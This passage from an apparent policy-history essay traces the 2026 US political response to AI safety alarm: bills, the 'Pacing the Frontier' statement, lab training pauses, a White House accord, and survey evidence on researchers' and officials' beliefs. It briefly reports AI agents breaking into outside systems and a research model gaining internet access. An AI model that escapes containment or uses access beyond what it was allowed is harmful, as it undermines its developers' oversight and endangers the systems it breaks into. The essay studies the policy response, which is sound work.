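Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill has three sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced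 in House*. The June draft shows that the sponsors had been working on the bill for at least seven weeks, although its timing makes it look like a response to the break-ins.

The AI Incident Reporting Act is a better example of a proposal that followed the incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced it by early August. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on the website of Lieu's office, promoted this bill and the kill-switch bill that Lieu and Moran had introduced together. The article called the break-ins "warning shots", the usual term for incidents that reveal a danger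 while there is still time to respond.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

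The signatories, who included many of the people running the AI laboratories, asked governments to make stopping possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The 2023 request that the laboratories stop for six months had come mostly from outside critics.

Their reason was that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival, so each one keeps going even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where people do worse by acting separately than they would by cooperating. A slowdown would also need a way to check that everyone was complying, including companies in China.

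Some people may have signed because it had become safe to do so, as in Granovetter's model. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and an Anthropic employee could see Amodei's name on the list. But Amodei and Pachocki belong to the elite whose beliefs are at issue here, and they signed a claim that their own field might need restraint.

OpenAI also began pausing some of its work for short periods. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited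 access to the internet. During that pause, the company did not train or evaluate its most capable models.

### Two weeks in September

The alarm peaked when Congress had little time left to act. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes how it began. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and presented it as a leap towards artificial general intelligence. On September 6 it said it had built an "automated research intern", and Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On September 8 OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

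Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on the same day as the mathematical result. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Also that day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's answer to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

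On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for Congress to pass safety rules before it adjourned. "The AI policy window is open, for now," he wrote, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Within a week, Everett and Gold wrote that the window for action before the midterms was essentially shut.

On September 15 Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, at an event organised by the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the 2023 pause letter. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers wanted stronger safeguards but disagreed about what those should be. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology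 before turning to rules at home, and it would be difficult to do that while negotiating a treaty with Xi.

Sanders also arranged a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had become a critic of the industry, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He invited nobody from the AI companies, as The Next Web noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Executives had taken part in the Senate's 2023 forums, where they discussed which rules they could accept.

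### Why Congress ran out of time

Coxon's warning raised attention in the week of September 8, but the election calendar had already left Congress little time to act. In *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Duball (2026) counted only 33 working days that the House and Senate would share between July 21 and the end of the year. A deal before November had looked unlikely even in early June, as the title of Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* indicates.

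Rising alarm also made it harder to choose a remedy, because more people proposed one. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Representative Ro Khanna wanted government certification of new models and a new federal agency. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with the power to compel evidence, while Mike Johnson, the Speaker, wanted to start with a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the companies. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent, but Basu found that they had no common position on what to do.

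Pre-emption divided even people who wanted safety rules. Some in Washington would accept federal standards only if they replaced state laws. Knapp, who lobbies for AI safety laws at the Alliance for Secure AI, warned in August that this dispute could block provisions with much wider support. More than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed federal attempts to override their laws. On September 16 a coalition of campaign groups set out its minimum terms in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Senators could not grant states that freedom and also give the industry a single national rulebook.

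Trump's opposition was the largest obstacle to federal regulation. On September 14 he said existing powers were already adequate for regulating and prosecuting technology companies. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, inferred that he would not sign a bill with new rules. The same day, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Basu therefore thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029, whoever won the midterms.

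The window for legislation may never have fully opened. There were several drafts and plenty of attention, but the president in office throughout was likely to veto them. If the window did open, the mid-September reports show it closing while belief in AI's capability was still rising, as Kingdon's theory allows.

### What became of the bills

| Proposal | What it would do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
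| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Make developers submit advanced models for testing before deployment | No timetable for a vote in mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require audits and transparency reports | Still in committee in early September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Require a kill switch that companies control | Rand Paul blocked it on September 16 |
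| Draft by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Make companies show that they take reasonable precautions | Talks at a standstill on September 29 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Introduced in September; did not become law |

Senator John Kennedy's bill, one of the mildest, left companies in control of the kill switch. When he asked for unanimous consent, Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which approves of Paul's decision, reports that he cited risks in the bill and the need to understand AI regulation better. A year earlier, Paul had also helped to defeat a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws.

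On September 10, people close to the talks told Gold that the draft by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and might appear the following week. Rozen's sources described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. Negotiators were discussing a role for the federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release, and a provision to stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on AI risks.

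By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He had earlier described the bill as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Coxon had warned about machines that people cannot control, but the senators took up dangers the government already had some experience handling.

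Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was nearly a year old and had bipartisan sponsors, so a lack of preparation can't explain why it did not advance. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Hawley's safety bill among three that nobody expected to make early progress. Hawley also opened an inquiry, which required no new law, into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach and gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions.

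Sanders and Casar introduced their ban later in September. In November, according to a critical article in the magazine Reason, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Scott Wiener had similarly narrowed his proposal in California between SB 1047 and SB 53, and he succeeded because the governor was willing to sign a smaller bill, but Casar had less reason to expect Trump to sign one.

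### Agreements instead of laws

On September 29, the day Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that they accepted:

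- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the rest.

The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not break into other systems. Several of them had recently had to admit that this had happened. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord created no legal duty, but it left open the option of putting the measures into law later.

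Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought Sacks was treating the job as done. If Sacks's view prevails, officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and the opportunity for legislation could be lost. If Amodei is right, the accord has given a future Congress a draft that six companies have already accepted.

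The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that on December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Those dates make it possible to tell whether a company has broken its promise, though they don't make the promise enforceable.

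Trump's language softened during these months. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had earlier called the danger a hoax, so his view of it seems to have changed more than his view of what government should do about it. All of these remarks are compatible with refusing to sign a new law.

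The companies took further steps on their own. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups and kept the right to redact confidential information and request publication delays.

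California was the main source of new binding rules. By September 10, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Illinois passed an AI accountability law that builds on those of California and New York.

| Measure | Binding? | On whom? |
|---|---|---|
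| Federal executive order, June | Partly | Federal agencies; AI developers may choose whether to take part |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, summer | Yes | Anthropic |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes | A state agency and people who sell AI audits; the deadlines are in 2028 and 2029 |
| White House accord, September | No | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Deadlines for outside auditors, December | No | The same six companies |
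| Training pauses and delays | No | OpenAI and Anthropic, which can end them at any time |
| Access for outside evaluators | By agreement | Each company and its chosen evaluators |

Many of the six companies' promises, including outside audits, resemble what the campaign groups and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had demanded. But the groups wanted the government to set the standards and make the audits compulsory, whereas the promises cover only companies willing to make them.

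### Capabilities, incidents or warnings?

The case that belief in AI's capability changed policy is strongest for the spring. Trump had begun his term by revoking Biden's order, but within two months of the Mythos announcement, three companies had agreed to government testing and Trump had signed an order to organise more of it. No employee petition or major break-in by an AI agent had yet become public. But Mythos was an unusual advance, because the ability that made it impressive also threatened banks and government agencies.

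General signs of AI's intelligence had less visible effect on safety policy. GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes result were at least as striking as Mythos, but officials could not tell from either what to protect. Bessent's remark about China suggests that such results may even have strengthened the case for racing, as AlphaGo's victory did in South Korea.

The incidents influenced the content of later measures. Moran's reporting bill, Hawley's inquiry and the accord's promise about breaking into other systems all deal with the kind of event OpenAI disclosed in July. The incidents also gave the employees' statement an example that politicians could understand, which safety advocates had lacked in 2023.

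Insiders' warnings attracted the most attention, but it is harder to find measures that they caused. Coxon's resignation probably made Klobuchar and Cruz hurry with their bill, but LaCasse overstates its influence in writing that it largely motivated the bill. Gold, whose reporting LaCasse drew on, described the bill as already in the works, and companies were commenting on a draft two days after Coxon resigned. The warnings may also have helped bring about the accord, which Trump presented as proof that an industry divided over safety could govern itself. Basu, however, links the accord more closely to that summer's safety failures.

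These causes overlap too much to rank confidently. Coxon and Pachocki were alarmed partly by what new models could do, and the break-ins also demonstrated capability. On timing alone, Mythos best explains the federal government's first steps, and the incidents best explain what the accord covered.

This evidence is much weaker than the archives for the 1970s. Rozen learned the terms of the Senate draft from an aide and lobbyists, while Knapp and the coalition that wrote to the Senate were campaigning for legislation. The companies supplied most of what is known about their own incidents, and they did not catch everything. The Next Web reports that two outside researchers found one OpenAI incident by searching the internet, and that six research groups later said the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites. No historian has yet read the White House's private papers, which might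 show that officials had decided on testing before Mythos. In early December it was too soon to know whether the companies would meet the deadlines for auditors, or what effect Anthropic and OpenAI's December 5 warning about encryption would have.

### Does alarm serve the companies?

Some of Trump's allies, including venture capitalists, saw the warnings as a ploy by the leading companies to get rules that favour them. A large company can afford audits and safety staff more easily than a new rival. The Next Web noted in September that OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules based on requirements it said it already met. Meanwhile, a political fund supported by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was spending money to oppose state regulation. A federal law that also blocked state laws could leave OpenAI with fewer obligations.

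Alex Bores, a New York legislator from the other side of politics, made the same complaint. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

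Self-interest is a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Coxon gave up his job and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which helped neither company. AI-related shares fell around the world on September 14 after company leaders called for slower development. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's leaked share prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

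The companies did slow themselves down to some extent, as Sacks had challenged them to. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A longer delay might achieve more but would hurt the company more. Still, the estimate supports the employees' main argument that one company can slow its own work without slowing the race much.

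Commercial interest seems to explain the companies' choice of rules better than it explains their alarm. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that would place no burden on its signatories until somebody used them, and the accord let companies choose their own auditors. A company would be giving up something it had lobbied to keep if it accepted compulsory audits by auditors it had not chosen and did not oppose state laws.

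## What surveys, attention counts and experiments show

Reporters covering Washington in 2026 could describe how alarmed their sources were, but not how many other people felt the same. Surveys can measure that, and they can also measure how far opinion moved if they ask the same question before and after a shift. Researchers have done this several times with AI scientists and the public, but hardly ever with legislators or ministers.

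### When AI researchers expect human-level machines

Michie took his poll of computer scientists once, in 1972. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, each time of people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Its main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. The table adds two surveys by other groups, which used different definitions:

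| Date of survey | Who answered | What they forecast | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 researchers from the same two conferences | Similar, but reworded | 2060, among people new to the survey |
| June–August 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | As in 2016 | 2060 |
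| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | A separate panel of experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens this century |

AI Impacts produces its dates by combining respondents' forecasts, so they are not the answer of a typical respondent. Each respondent gives three estimates, such as a 10% chance within ten years, and AI Impacts fits a curve through them. It then averages everyone's curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% and the combined date is 2040, although neither researcher thinks the chances are even.

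*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) can't show whether AlphaGo changed researchers' minds, because its survey began seven weeks after the match and earlier surveys had used less demanding definitions. Two-thirds of respondents, whose careers had typically lasted six years, said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. That fits Greg Brockman's account of a boom that began in 2012.

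Later surveys show no delayed effect either. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, resurveyed in 2019 people who had answered in 2016 and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, despite three more years of progress that included AlphaGo's later victories. Changes to the wording of the questions may explain some of this shift. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used almost the same questions as the 2016 survey and found that the date had hardly changed.

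After ChatGPT's release, AI researchers began to expect human-level AI much sooner. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the forecast date came forward thirteen years in about fourteen months, after moving only one year in the previous six years. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Researchers moved 21 of 32 tasks earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. They seem to have revised their view of the whole route to human-level AI more than that of the next few steps.

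This is the best measurement of a belief shift in any of the five episodes, but the surveys show only that opinion moved at some point between August 2022 and autumn 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, two famous open letters and much official activity all fell in that interval.

### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts randomly gives respondents one of two forms of each question about when a milestone will happen. Half give the year by which it has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half estimate the chance that it will happen within a given period, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, so the answers should match. But in 2023, respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who estimated chances put it 34 years away.

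AI Impacts found a second, larger difference by asking some respondents when machines could take over every *occupation*, instead of every *task*. The date for occupations was 2116, about seventy years later than for tasks. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. People may imagine physical work when they think of occupations, or they may forget the instruction to consider only what is feasible. AI Impacts also asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all occupations, and thinking through examples may have made people more cautious.

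The choice of wording therefore made more difference to the forecasts than what researchers learned in the year of ChatGPT. But it can't explain the change between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings both times. Even the wording that produced the longer forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with a combined 37 years in 2022. An adviser could safely tell a minister that researchers had brought their forecasts forward, but it would be much less safe to say that they expect human-level AI in 2047.

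Survey results also depend on who answers. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. A survey with more respondents from Asia would have produced an earlier date without anyone changing their mind. Response rates were low, at 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace's team compared the people who answered in 2016 with a sample of those who didn't and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, though people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

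### Earlier dates without more fear

The same surveys show that belief in AI's capability and concern about its dangers can move separately:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Respondents who want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Average probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 9% | 14% | 9% |

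Support for safety research rose by twenty percentage points while the expected date of advanced AI stayed the same. When that date moved much earlier, support hardly changed and the average estimated probability of disaster fell. The growth of the safety field after 2016 may have made the subject more respectable among researchers, regardless of when they expected advanced AI, but the surveys didn't collect respondents' reasons.

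This is partly because the question about outcomes tells respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, so someone who now expects it sooner has no logical reason to change their answer. But AI Impacts also asked directly how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

Experts associate faster AI progress with greater danger when asked to compare slow and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June 2026 wave of the institute's monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Many thought that faster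 progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. A shift in beliefs about AI progress could therefore raise concern, but the 2022 and 2023 surveys recorded a large shift that didn't.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, social scientists O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers the probability of extinction. They argue that this treats researchers as if they could foresee the future and hides how varied their concerns are. In their own survey, from the summer of 2024, they asked respondents which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

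The results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan's question shows what comes to mind first, while AI Impacts' question shows what people say about a danger once someone describes it. Neither measures how much money or regulation researchers think the danger deserves. O'Donovan's response rate was also only 7.6%, about half that of AI Impacts in 2023.

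### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to detecting a shift as it happens, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include computer scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey wave from April and May 2026. Both experts and superforecasters thought artificial general intelligence had an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

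This doesn't mean that experts had become more cautious since 2023, when the forecast was 2047. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier. But the forecast date is when most panel members will *agree* that such AI exists, and they may take years to agree.

The institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale up to 10 that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The survey wave ended nearly five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it showed a small upward drift.

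The panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey wave had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, already close to the year-end forecast.

In 2023, researchers thought AI was 27 years from being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution.

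Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. An official who dismissed the companies' forecasts as marketing would have done worse than one who expected progress to take somewhat longer than the companies said. But this evidence covers only one period, and the same approach would have misled an official in 1984, when it would have meant trusting the people who sold expert systems.

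By November some specialists had changed their minds sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's new forecast of when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. The member who expected this soonest had previously given it an even chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They were reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. These few forecasters already expected rapid progress, so we can't infer from their change of mind what most experts thought.

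In July, a larger group of 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. One of them, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI she was still surprised every few months by how fast it advanced, however often she updated her predictions. But the petition has no earlier round to compare it with, so it can't be used to measure how much the signatories' beliefs changed.

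### What officials believe

Surveys of researchers are a poor guide to what officials believe. A researcher reads technical papers, while a senator is more likely to meet company heads, campaigners and the few scientists who appear on television. Officials can also know what researchers think and disregard it, as the National Science and Technology Council did in 2016.

Surveys of researchers can also influence the debate they are supposed to measure. AI Impacts finished collecting answers for its 2022 survey almost four months before ChatGPT was released. It lists nine articles and interviews from 2023 that cited the results, five of them in the *New York Times*. Readers who came across the survey that year were seeing opinions researchers had held before ChatGPT created wide interest in them.

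Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners, including policymakers, military planners and technical experts. They asked each person to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from AI and to say how much risk would be acceptable. A majority put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. Most also leaned towards caution over speed. Respondents agreed that the government lacked its own capacity to test AI systems, but disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it was too late.

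In the report's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that this community had largely reached the right verdict, but that this had not been enough to make its institutions act. Their conclusion matters for all five episodes because, if they are right, informing officials better would not remove the main obstacle. One reason to be careful with the results is that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. Another is that the survey was the first of its kind, so it can't show whether these people had recently become more worried.

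In Europe, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a version of the Delphi method that tries to bring out disagreements instead of producing a consensus. They invited 203 specialists in mid-2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Only five in each round were policymakers, from the European Commission and Parliament. Of the 22 people who answered in the first round, eight (36%) expected AI to transform society within two decades and four (18%) expected extreme risks.

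The numbers are too small to show what European officials think, but the comments cover feasibility and enforcement, which a yes-or-no question would miss. Participants tended to think that the policies they most wanted, such as a greater role for citizens, were unlikely to happen. They also agreed that the success of European regulation would depend more on enforcement than on its exact scope. Two years later, a unit of 36 people became responsible for evaluating the most capable models. Officials who doubt that a measure is feasible may not propose it, even if they have come to believe in AI's capabilities.

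### Public opinion and counts of attention

Before ChatGPT, public belief that advanced AI was near was not enough to make Washington act. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of 2,000 Americans that appeared in January 2019, found that the public gave machines a 50% chance of beating the typical person at almost all economically important tasks by 2026. Researchers at the time expected human-level AI around 2061. The public's definition was easier to meet, but a pilot survey with another definition also produced early dates. A third of the public expected such machines to do more harm than good, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Yet there was no visible demand for Congress to act, perhaps because people can give pollsters alarming answers about subjects they rarely think about.

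By 2026 the concern was more specific. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which was the administration's stated reason for refusing to slow down. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

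The October poll may help explain why this had so little effect on Congress. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party would handle it better, so neither had much to gain by taking up the issue. Respondents could also call any number of goals important, so politicians couldn't tell from the answers what voters would give up. About as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control, and most also wanted it to protect the environment and grow the economy.

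Polls by campaign groups need to be read with more care. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 86% of respondents supported a guaranteed off switch and only 16% wanted to pre-empt state AI laws. Few people object to an off switch when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. The finding on pre-emption is more informative because that proposal was under active consideration and had powerful supporters. It also shows how far public opinion was from the bargain being discussed in the Senate.

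Researchers' opinions on the speed of AI progress also seem to have changed, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. In 2023 AI Impacts asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a researcher could feel more optimistic about slower progress without wanting anyone to impose it.

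Attention counts don't rely on survey answers. Stanford University's AI Index counts how often legislators mention AI in official proceedings. Its 2024 edition found that mentions across 49 countries nearly doubled, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. This is good evidence that ChatGPT brought AI to legislators' attention. But a speech about winning the AI race and a speech about extinction each count as one mention. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments acted on AI in 2025 but moved in different directions, which a rising count of mentions would not have shown.

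Counts of news articles and internet searches have further problems as measures of attention to AI safety. Journalists write more about AI when companies release more products. Someone who searches for "ChatGPT" is probably trying to use it rather than looking for information about regulation. To measure attention to safety, a researcher would have to count phrases such as "loss of control" and check what people meant by them.

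### Which came first?

The usual account of policy change has belief rising first, then attention, then official action. The table compares this order with the three upward episodes, combining the surveys with the official acts and reported events described earlier:

| Episode | When belief rose | When attention rose | When officials acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Among researchers, gradually from about 2012; no survey from just before AlphaGo | March in South Korea; by May in the White House | March: South Korean money for industry. October: White House report, with no new safety law |
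| 2023 | Among researchers, between August 2022 and autumn 2023 | January to May: legislators' statements, open letters, a Senate hearing | July to November: company commitments, Biden's order, the safety institutes |
| 2026 | Slightly in the expert panel by May; sharply among some forecasters by November | April in a House subcommittee; September across Congress | May and June: testing agreements, Trump's order, export controls. September: White House accord |

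It is impossible to test whether changes in elite belief preceded safety policy in the United States in 2016, because nobody measured belief early enough and little safety policy followed. South Korea fits the claim that sudden changes in belief lead to policy well, but its programme was intended to support industry rather than safety.

In 2023, legislators and executives expressed alarm in the first half of the year and governments acted in the second, which looks like the expected sequence. The survey evidence is weaker than the table suggests. AI Impacts collected its answers after the White House had obtained the companies' commitments, so the survey can't show that researchers changed their minds before officials acted. For evidence that beliefs changed first, we have to rely on individual cases, such as the article Ted Lieu published in January.

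The pattern does not hold in 2026. Officials reached the testing agreements and signed the June order months before attention peaked in September, and before experts' forecasts changed most sharply. There seem to have been two sequences, one beginning with Mythos in April and the other with the July break-ins. The second drew more attention, but its main federal result was a voluntary accord.

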